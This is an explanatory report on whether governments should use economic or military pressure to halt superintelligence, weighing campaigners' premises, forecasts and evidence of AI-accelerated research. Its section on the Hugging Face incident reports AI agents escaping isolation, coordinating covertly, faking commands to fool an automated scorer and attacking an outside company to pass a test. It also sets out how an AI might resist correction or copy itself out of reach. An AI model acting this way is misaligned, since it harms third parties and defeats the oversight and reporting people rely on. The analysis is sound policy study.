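# Should National Leaders Use Economic and Military Pressure to Stop Superintelligence?

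## What is being proposed, and what does the argument assume?

Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, is a hypothetical AI system that would far exceed humans in nearly all cognitive work, including strategy, science and AI research. Some researchers, campaigners and legislators believe such a system could kill everyone. They want national leaders to outlaw its development at home and prevent it abroad through trade restrictions, sanctions, alliances and, as a last resort, armed force. Critics reply that the danger is too speculative to justify such measures, that the pressure would fail, or that it would cause a war or speed up the race to build ASI.

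The debate borrows terms from both AI research and the study of war. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. This includes a world where people survive under machines they cannot overrule. Frontier AI means the most capable general models at a given time and the projects that build them. These projects need compute, the computing power of thousands of specialised chips running in data centres. Engineers measure the compute used to train a model in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed. Compute matters politically because chips are physical objects with known makers and buyers, so a government can find them more easily than it can find an idea for a better algorithm.

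Leverage here means any way for one state to make it harder or more harmful for another to continue developing AI, from refusing to sell it chips to bombing its data centres. Deterrence uses threats to prevent an act that has not begun, while compellence uses them to end one already under way. Compellence is usually harder, since the target has to back down in public. Proposals about superintelligence tend to mix the two. Nobody has built superintelligence, so a warning against building it is deterrence, but the frontier projects that might lead to it are already running, and closing them takes compellence. The superpowers in AI are the United States and China. Middle powers, such as Britain, Germany and Japan, have economic or military weight but cannot match those two in frontier AI. Some campaigners hope that a coalition of middle powers could put pressure on both.

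### From a magazine article to draft laws

In March 2023 an open letter called on AI developers to pause for six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, thought a six-month pause was far too little. His TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would track every advanced chip sold, cap the compute that anyone may use for training, and lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter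 by airstrike". He added that allied nuclear states should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to prevent large training runs.

Readers focused on the words about a country outside the agreement. In a long dispute about the article on the forum LessWrong, some compared the plan with existing arms treaties, which states also back with force. Others answered that a treaty binds only those who sign it, and that bombing a state that never signed amounts to preventive war. Defenders on a sister forum said that diplomacy and sanctions would come first and that smaller states would probably give in before anyone launched a missile. They may be right, but that doesn't answer the objection that those states never consented to the treaty.

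Three years later, Yudkowsky (2026) explained in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* what he had meant. He wants the chips gathered into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. Like tax law, the rule would be backed by force, and everyone would know in advance what triggers that force and could avoid it. He rejects violence by individuals because he thinks it would be useless as well as wrong. He also rejects using nuclear weapons against a data centre, since a conventional missile would be enough. He keeps one hard part of his 2023 position. If North Korea, with perhaps 50 nuclear bombs, built an unmonitored data centre and ignored every warning, he would still want the great powers to destroy it and risk retaliation, which he thinks is unlikely.

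In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the wider case in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* described their position as allowing no middle ground and treating safety testing and graded regulation as distractions from a global shutdown.

Andrea Miotti, the founder of the British-based campaign group ControlAI, makes a narrower demand. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, published by the broadcaster LBC in September 2026, he asked for a ban on superintelligence alone, allowing AI for defence, science and commerce to continue. Strong countries would prohibit superintelligence at home and then seek bilateral agreements, "backed by credible deterrence" and verified through the West's control over chips. He does not want a global regulator. Later that month, in *Governments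 Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning shot. By then his group's draft bill to ban superintelligence had reached the British Parliament, where Alex Sobel MP introduced it on 8 September, and more than 70 members of both houses had asked the prime minister to support it. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

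### The six premises

Yudkowsky and Miotti disagree about how much AI to stop and who should supervise the rest, but they reason along the same path. It has six steps:

1. Superintelligence could plausibly end human life or human control.
2. It could come within the terms of leaders now in office.
3. A project anywhere endangers everyone.
4. Voluntary restraint will not hold.
5. States have levers that can stop or delay it.
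6. Using those levers is less dangerous than not using them.

For premise 1, Yudkowsky starts from how developers make these systems. They write a fairly small program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the model behaves as they want, but nobody can tell from those numbers what the model will do in a new situation. Methods of control that work on weaker systems may fail on much stronger ones, and such a failure may leave nobody to try again. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), former UK Defence Secretary Des Browne compared the situation with the first atomic test in 1945. Some Manhattan Project physicists feared that the test might ignite the atmosphere, so they did the calculation and found the danger extremely remote. Browne wrote that AI scientists have no such calculation, and that many of them warn the danger is not remote.

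Most critics dispute premise 1. A reviewer of the book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, judged its central thesis unproven because it rests on three open questions. Chilson (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, wrote that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence and that Yudkowsky and Soares have none. Both are responding to a book whose title says that everyone dies, but premise 1 is a much weaker claim. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Someone who accepts Hinton's figure can reject the book's near-certainty and still accept premise 1, so a critic has to show that the chance is tiny to refute the premise.

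Premise 2 is about time. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* cited leading experts who expected superintelligence in less than ten years. A month later, *The AI Ban We Need* (Miotti, 2025) said that many expected it within five. Ten years is longer than two American presidential terms, so the first forecast doesn't establish the premise as worded. A better defence is that agreements take a long time. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, entered into force in 1970, 25 years after the first atomic test. If a ban on superintelligence took even a third as long, today's leaders would have to begin it, even if their successors finished it. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is many decades away will reject the premise either way.

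The third premise makes a domestic question international. When campaigners asked Yudkowsky about a national halt to new data centres, he replied that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from a data centre abroad. On this view, partial success achieves little. Preventing one coal plant leaves the atmosphere slightly cleaner, but shutting down 5 per cent of AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly. This assumes that no one could contain a superintelligence once it existed. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, gives an example that suggests otherwise: AI could help to design a virus, but it could also help to produce the vaccine. If defence generally keeps pace with attack, a reckless project abroad is a serious problem but would not kill everyone. However, the example involves a human misusing AI as a tool, so it is weaker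 evidence about a system that acts for itself.

Premise 4 can be true even if the people running AI companies aren't reckless. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit. Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (2026), saw no sign that they would. Yudkowsky explains this by saying that everybody is replaceable. If Hassabis tried to close his laboratory, its owners would replace him; if the owners closed it, the researchers would go elsewhere and competitors would get the chips it no longer bought. Some evidence points the other way, since the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for "pacing" AI development in September 2026, as Miotti himself notes. He objects that a slower approach to superintelligence still ends in superintelligence. That is an objection to what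 the companies offered, but premise 4 depends on whether they would keep to it.

Supporters defend premise 5 mainly by pointing to chips, which frontier projects need in huge numbers and which the West can withhold. They also cite the nuclear precedent, including the American strike on Iran in June 2025. The sharpest doubts about sabotage come from the supporters' own camp. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) concluded that sabotaging a determined state's AI project would probably delay it without stopping it. The premise as worded requires only delay, but a leader still has to ask what the extra time would be for.

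Simple arithmetic shows what premise 6 claims. Let *p* be the chance of an AI catastrophe if governments apply no pressure, *s* the share of that chance which pressure would remove, and *w* the chance that the pressure itself causes a disaster of similar size, such as a nuclear war. Pressure then reduces the total danger, roughly, when *s* × *p* is greater than *w*. Suppose *p* is 10 per cent, Hinton's lower figure, and assume for illustration that pressure removes half of it. The chance of an AI catastrophe falls by 5 percentage points, which is enough to justify a policy that adds 1 point of war risk but not one that adds 8. If *p* is only 1 per cent, the reduction is half a point. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, which makes it less bad than extinction and strengthens the case for pressure. A ban would also deprive the world of whatever good the forbidden systems might have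 done, which weakens the case. The Persuasion piece emphasises this loss, listing asteroid strikes and runaway climate change among the threats that advanced AI might help to avert.

An early critic in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of the TIME article wrote that Yudkowsky's plan makes sense if doom is more than 99 per cent likely and is insane if it is below 20 per cent. The formula doesn't support applying those thresholds to every measure. The critic was considering American bombing of Chinese data centres, where *w* is very large; an export ban carries a much smaller *w* and might pass at a far lower estimate of doom. Premise 6 therefore has to be argued separately for each form of pressure. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) leaves open whether deterrence in general would, on balance, raise the risk from AI that escapes its makers' control, though it favours enforcing agreements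 because enforcement makes cheating less attractive.

### The argument from belief

All six premises could be true and one government could still refuse to stop. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares address that case. They first answer that a state that understood the danger would not want to build superintelligence, just as North Korea does not want to start a nuclear war it could not survive. They suggest that people who expect defection are picturing a different gamble, with a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. They admit that some government might take that bet, or might believe those were the odds.

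Their second answer addresses governments that don't believe in the danger. Suppose the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain all sincerely think that their own survival depends on nobody building superintelligence, and say plainly that they will treat any attempt as a threat to their lives. A leader who finds the theory absurd still has good reason not to defy them, as long as he believes they mean it. This makes the task of persuasion much smaller, since campaigners need to convince only the strongest governments and can rely on those governments' threats to deter the rest.

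The scheme depends on the major powers really sharing a belief in the danger, and on outsiders finding their threats credible. MIRI's essay on deterrence divides credibility into capability, the means to carry out a threat, and will, the resolve to do it despite the harm to oneself. Shared belief helps mainly with will. A threat to bomb a nuclear-armed state over a computing facility would normally sound like a bluff, because retaliation would do more damage than destroying the facility could justify. The threat is more believable from a government that expects to die if it does nothing. But fear doesn't give that government the means to find a hidden data centre or destroy a hardened one. Deterrence also depends on what the other side hopes to gain, and a state that expects superintelligence to give it permanent dominance may accept heavy punishment to build it.

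The argument is therefore strongest when the holdout, a state that stays outside an agreement and continues the forbidden activity, is small and both superpowers oppose it. The argument is much weaker if the holdout is the United States or China, because the coalition then loses one of its two strongest members and has to oppose it.

Yudkowsky insists on blunt language because, on the readings of history he cites, Hitler in 1939 and Saddam Hussein in 1990 took soft diplomatic wording to mean that nobody would fight. MIRI researchers followed this advice when they drafted a model treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It openly names military action as a last resort, to also deter governments that wrongly expect to benefit from superintelligence.

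The belief is mostly missing so far. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the published version of that draft, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Hunt describes countries competing desperately for investment from the companies racing towards superintelligence. A foreign leader who sees a government court those companies has little reason to think it fears for its survival, whatever its ministers say.

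### Three aims behind the same pressure

People who support a ban on chip exports may want it to serve quite different purposes.

One purpose of such pressure is to stop every country from developing superintelligence, including the country applying the pressure. Article I of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, forbids each party to develop superintelligence and requires it to prevent others from doing so within its territory. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from Senator Sanders's office, describes an American bill with the same aim. Individuals who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and the United States would pursue international agreements, allied coordination and export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* likewise treats a domestic prohibition as the first step towards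 an international one.

Another purpose of pressure is to stop only a rival. A government with this aim withholds chips from its competitor while its own companies keep working, and hopes to build superintelligence first. The six premises don't support this aim. If a project anywhere endangers everyone, so does the project at home, and a leader who exempts it must think either that superintelligence is less dangerous than stated in premise 1 or that his own engineers can control it. But the target of an embargo cannot easily tell whether the aim is to stop everyone or only a rival, and if it suspects the second, it has a strong reason to speed up its own work. Yudkowsky recognized this in 2023, when he wrote that China would need to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence in which states expect rivals to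 sabotage any bid for AI dominance, mixes the two purposes because it combines threats against the other side with limits at home.

Governments can also use pressure to bargain for safety conditions, such as inspections, a limit on certain experiments or a slower pace. Yudkowsky mentions that the campaigners who wanted a national halt to data centres later added a rule against exporting AI chips to any country without similar regulation, which is this kind of leverage. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), because its researchers think that people cannot prevent it but can be readier when it comes. Bargaining and prohibition are not always clearly distinct. The 2025 call that Browne and more than 800 other public figures signed would lift its ban once scientists agreed that superintelligence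 could be built safely and the public consented. In practice, a government that is bargaining can lift its sanctions once the other side admits inspectors, while one that wants nobody to build superintelligence has to keep them until the other side's project closes, and has to close its own as well.

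## Is the danger likely and near enough to act on?

Before deciding whether to put pressure on other countries, a leader has to settle whether a superintelligence could escape human control and whether anyone could build one soon. No experiment can answer either question directly, but both depend on smaller claims, and researchers now have evidence about some of them.

### How people could lose control

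The argument starts with how models are trained. Developers adjust a model until it scores well, but they never write a goal into it, and quite different aims can produce the same scores. A model rewarded for passing tests may have learned to do the task or just to get a pass, and the developer cannot tell which until a case comes up where the model can pass without doing the task. Researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers intended.

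Today, developers who notice such a fault can retrain the model. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that this remedy could fail once AI systems do most AI research. Their co-authors include AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress so fast that years of advances take months or less. AI systems that are good at research enlarge the research workforce, which then builds better systems that enlarge it again. If AI matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one frontier developer's compute could support the equivalent of millions of them, compared with the thousands of people such companies now employ.

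Whether this loop speeds up or dies away depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, so that doubling efficiency also doubles the effective workforce. If *r* is below 1, good ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress fades. If *r* is 1, progress continues at the same pace. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles the workforce for the next round, and progress accelerates. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster within about 18 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

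Faster AI development would be harder to control because people would drop out of the work. They would have fewer chances to spot faults and would gradually lose the expertise to fix them. Developers could use AI to monitor AI, but nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. A misaligned system doing AI research could also pass its faults on to its successor, deliberately or not.

The last step is that the system resists correction. Being shut down or retrained would make almost any goal harder for a system to achieve, so one that plans well enough would have reason to prevent both, even without malice or a survival instinct. It might behave well until its developers could no longer correct it, or copy itself to computers they can't reach. Chan and colleagues describe networks of such systems that people could not easily contain, with human extinction as the extreme outcome.

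### Where sceptics say the chain breaks

Some sceptics doubt that superintelligence is well defined. Donovan (2025), in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, argued that nobody knows how to measure it or whether today's chips and language models are the right way to build it. His claim that the models are bad at maths is out of date. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. Independent mathematicians think the proof is almost certainly valid, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*. Donovan's point about measurement has held up better, and the lack of an agreed measure makes forecasts hard to compare.

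Others doubt that using AI to do AI research would set off an explosion in capabilities, because ideas have to be tested and tests use compute. The limited data available suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier models grow. Chan and colleagues concede that nobody knows whether they do. A single large training run can also take three months or more, and a few tasks that AI cannot do might delay all the rest. These obstacles could slow or prevent an explosion. They wouldn't make a misaligned system safe, but they would give people more time to notice and correct it.

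A further objection is that intelligence alone doesn't confer power over the physical world. New weapons and factories need experiments, materials and supply chains, and AI might become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it was superhuman at everything. It might also speed up safety research. Persuasion gives the example of AI designing both a virus and its vaccine. Chan and colleagues make a good point in reply, which is that a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and inject it into one person after another. AI could therefore help the attacker more in biology, even if attack and defence may both move at the speed of AI in computer security.

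### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out a long task by issuing its own commands. OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, where each must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code. Two researchers from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the attack. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs it from about 1,300 transcripts and a dump of the agents' messages.

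ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its programs cannot be broken in the specified way. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but some found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and within hours they had worked out how to generate the hidden codes. But the models' written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any code obtained improperly, so they looked for ways to fool it.

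About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, mostly to find clues about how the scorer worked. Fortune (2026) had earlier described them as looking for answers to the test. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined in anyway. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contain faked commands, where an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The investigators found only small trials of this trick, and in the cases they saw, the agents were trying to deceive the scorer rather than people.

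This incident is strong evidence for the first part of the loss-of-control argument. OpenAI wanted the agents to exploit a particular weakness and told them that other methods would fail the test. To get a pass, the agents broke out of their isolation and attacked an outside company. The incident is weaker evidence for the last part of the argument, because the agents were after a test score, and the attack subsided on 12 July as many of their runs ended and they found little of use about the scorer. Some agents ruined their own chances at the test to gather information for the others. That is hardly self-preservation, but a group whose members will sacrifice themselves for a shared aim could be harder to control than one agent protecting itself.

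The conditions were also unusual. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved, and the company had switched off its safeguards against hacking for the test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack, but the METR and Redwood team did not check the report. According to the security news site CyberScoop, OpenAI also acknowledged that the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier, so the company had failed to stop it when the problem was smaller.

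The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and answered seven questions agreed in advance. A government would most want to know whether the agents would have done something worse, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether it was part of a wider pattern, but the questions did not cover these. The team also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the material, and could not rule out that it had misled them. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests.

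### Is AI speeding up its own development?

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In January 2026 METR (2026) revised its set of tasks and found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with 109 days under the old set. The revision also cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent, so the figure for any one model depends heavily on which tasks METR includes. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the newest models have reached that range. Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that longer tasks are increasingly expensive to build and check.

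The test tasks are tidier than real work, so a model with a 16-hour horizon can't necessarily do two days of anyone's job. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google and found that AI could handle only far shorter tasks there than the forecasts implied. At 80 per cent reliability, the length of real task that OpenAI's systems could complete also grew much more slowly than forecast from June to October. Naam had little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published the same detail. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. The two findings are compatible, since test scores can accelerate while usefulness at work lags behind, but neither measures whether a more capable system will accept correction.

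Anthropic publishes estimates of how much AI speeds up its research. In its public August report, it said the effect was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below 2 and described exceeding 2 as plausible. In September the company still reported no sustained doubling attributable to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the AI commentator Zvi, points out that Anthropic's documentation for its new model that month put the speed-up at 1.5 or more.

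METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far that AI is accelerating AI research. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. From these estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times faster. That is less than the doubling Anthropic denied in September, so METR's findings and Anthropic's denial conflict less than the headlines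 suggested.

However, the estimate depends heavily on how the analysis is done. Other reasonable methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that AI made them up to 12 times faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company as much. METR saw no sign of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion.

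Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap. He may be right, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

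Faster research gives people less time to solve the control problem. It doesn't show that the systems are misaligned, and people still direct the work at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

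### What the forecasters are forecasting

Published forecasts differ by more than 20 years, partly because they concern different events. The AI Futures Project forecasts milestones inside AI companies. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved its forecast for an "automated coder" earlier, mainly because the time horizons METR measures were growing faster than expected. By August, the forecasters had less trust in forecasts based on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) admitted that nobody knows what time horizon would mark an automated coder, or whether any finite one would, and added methods based on programmers' productivity and company revenue. In response to METR's report on Anthropic, the forecasters then revised their forecast again, predicting a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027.

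In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and people with strong forecasting records a much broader question: when would AI outperform nearly all professionals in every job that is mainly non-physical? The forecasting site Metaculus has separate questions for a "weakly general" AI and a fully general one. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi gives a somewhat more cautious answer to the AI Futures Project's question.

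| Forecast | Milestone | Date or probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | A leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028, previously late 2029 | Leans on METR's time-horizon trend |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | 50% before 2029 | Made before METR's report on Anthropic |
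| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | The same | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Zvi, November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Nobody slows development |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | AI completes AI research projects that take people months | Mid-2028 | Recent trends continue; the extrapolation is tentative |
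| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | It happens before 2100, which the median panellist thinks 80% likely |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI; first general AI system | August 2028; October 2032 | Differs from the other definitions of general AI |

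None of these milestones is superintelligence, though the AI Futures Project's expert-beating AI comes close. An automated researcher could exist in 2027 without leading to superintelligence soon afterwards if *r* were low or compute ran short. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered in April and May, before METR's report and the Riemann proof.

The early dates are also somewhat suspect. Less than three months before the November update, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of the speed-up that METR's figures implied. Progress may really have surprised the forecasters, but the result also shows how little the model could be trusted, and they are still working out where it went wrong. In April, Kokotajlo had cut one key requirement from a three-year task horizon to one year because a new AI model impressed him.

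Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a November essay that "superintelligence is arriving" and that what people do over the next year will have great consequences, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He gave no probability. He believes AI is already intelligent enough to surpass people in every field and lacks only specialist knowledge, practical connections to the world and experiments. He relies heavily on the Riemann proof, because he thinks AI research is far less demanding. But mathematicians can check a proof line by line, and computers can do much of the checking, while running a company or developing a drug gives slower and less certain feedback. Sceptics see the missing experiments, which Wang treats as a remaining detail, as one of the main obstacles.

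Other warnings are more urgent. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted him but noted that most people who share his concerns expect such extreme risks in a few years, not months. Hinton has said Congress has "maybe a year" to act, according to Common Dreams.

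A leader can weigh conflicting forecasts without deciding which is right. Suppose she gives the AI Futures Project a one-in-four chance of being broadly correct. If it is, she puts the probability of expert-beating AI before 2028 at 50 per cent, the middle of the project's range. If it isn't, she puts the probability at 5 per cent. Her overall estimate is 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 5, or about 16 per cent. She can therefore think the project is probably wrong and still have reason to prepare for such AI during her term. This supports premise 2 as a claim about what could happen, but it does not make superintelligence in 2027 the most likely outcome.

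### What a 10 per cent chance of extinction means

Evan Hubinger, who researches alignment at Anthropic, has put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at over 10 per cent. That is close to the lower end of Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent.

A stated probability of extinction summarizes someone's beliefs, including beliefs about how governments and companies will behave. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody can count how often one escapes control. By contrast, an insurer can calculate the risk of a car crash from millions of journeys, and even an engineer estimating the risk of a new reactor at least knows how often pumps and valves fail.

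The chance of extinction from misaligned superintelligence depends heavily on the probabilities assigned to four steps. Somebody must build superintelligence, it must be misaligned, people must fail to correct it, and the failure must be fatal. If each step has a 50 per cent chance given the ones before it, the total is about 6 per cent. But a rapid intelligence explosion would leave less time to find and correct faults, so the later failures may tend to occur together. If the last three steps each have a 70 per cent chance, the total rises to 17 per cent. If all four have a 20 per cent chance, it falls to 0.16 per cent. No experiment has yet ruled out any of these sets of probabilities.

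Laboratory staff know things that outsiders don't, as the redactions in METR's report show. But they are an unusual group, since some may have joined to work on safety because they worry about extinction, and people who find the idea silly have less reason to publish an estimate. Company leaders may also gain from making their products sound either powerful or safe. Hubinger's figure is therefore useful evidence that informed people take the danger seriously, but it doesn't measure the danger itself.

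### How much proof should a government require?

The precautionary case for acting early is that waiting for proof is risky. Extinction is permanent, and the clearest evidence that a system can escape control might be its escape. Laws, inspectors and treaties also take years to set up, whereas an intelligence explosion might take months. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare, then act as the evidence comes in. But if a coercive policy could start a major war, precaution is also a reason to be careful about the policy.

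Critics object that this sort of reasoning could justify any policy, as long as someone describes a terrible enough disaster. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is equivalent, on average, to 8,000 deaths. If we also count the generations who would never be born, an even smaller chance seems to outweigh every ordinary concern. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name Yudkowsky coined years before his campaign against superintelligence.

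Supporters reply that the probabilities they have in mind are not tiny. At 10 per cent, the argument doesn't need future generations or astronomical numbers, because most people would refuse to board a plane with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. Someone who thinks Hinton overstates the danger tenfold still gets 1 to 2 per cent. This is a good answer to the charge of Pascal's mugging, but not to a critic who rejects the estimates themselves and thinks the true figure could be one in a million. The two sides then have to go back to the steps of the argument, where Hugging Face makes the first step harder to dismiss and leaves the last uncertain.

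The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, has published a different objection, that governments should deal with the harms AI is already causing before speculative ones, because officials have limited time and people harmed by fraud or discrimination today have a stronger claim on it than the possible victims of a machine that doesn't exist. This is persuasive when the two compete for the same staff and money, but often they don't. The attack on Hugging Face was a present harm, and rules that make companies report such incidents would also help to detect worse ones. The objection is stronger against sanctions or military threats, which would take much of a leader's attention and do little to reduce fraud.

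The evidence required depends on the measure, as does the acceptable risk of war. Requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research costs little and is easy to reverse, so a small chance of catastrophe is enough to justify it. Closing a profitable industry requires much better evidence. Measures should also make sense if the forecasts are wrong in either direction. Zvi argues that a plan is inadequate if it needs more time than 2027 might allow, or if it collapses when nothing dramatic happens that year.

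Governments could get better evidence fairly quickly, because companies already hold much of what they need, including the material Anthropic withheld from METR's readers. A legislature can order a company to show such material to inspectors in confidence, so that it doesn't help competitors. Persuading a foreign government is harder, because it would have to trust another country's inspectors or be allowed to send its own.

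## What would other states be asked to stop, and how could anyone check?

A government that threatens sanctions or force has to say what would satisfy it. If it tells another country only to stop building superintelligence, that country's leaders can deny that they are, and nobody can prove them wrong, because no test shows in advance whether a project will produce it. So the demand has to cover something that inspectors can see or measure. The target also needs some assurance that the pressure will end once it complies, because a state that expects to stay under sanctions whatever it does has little reason to stop.

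The fullest attempt to meet these conditions is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI's Technical Governance Team released in November 2025. Its fifteen articles would create a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft limits computing and research. It presumes that anyone who trains a model beyond those limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so a state accused of breaking them can't defend itself merely by claiming that its intentions were harmless.

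### Superintelligence and its precursors

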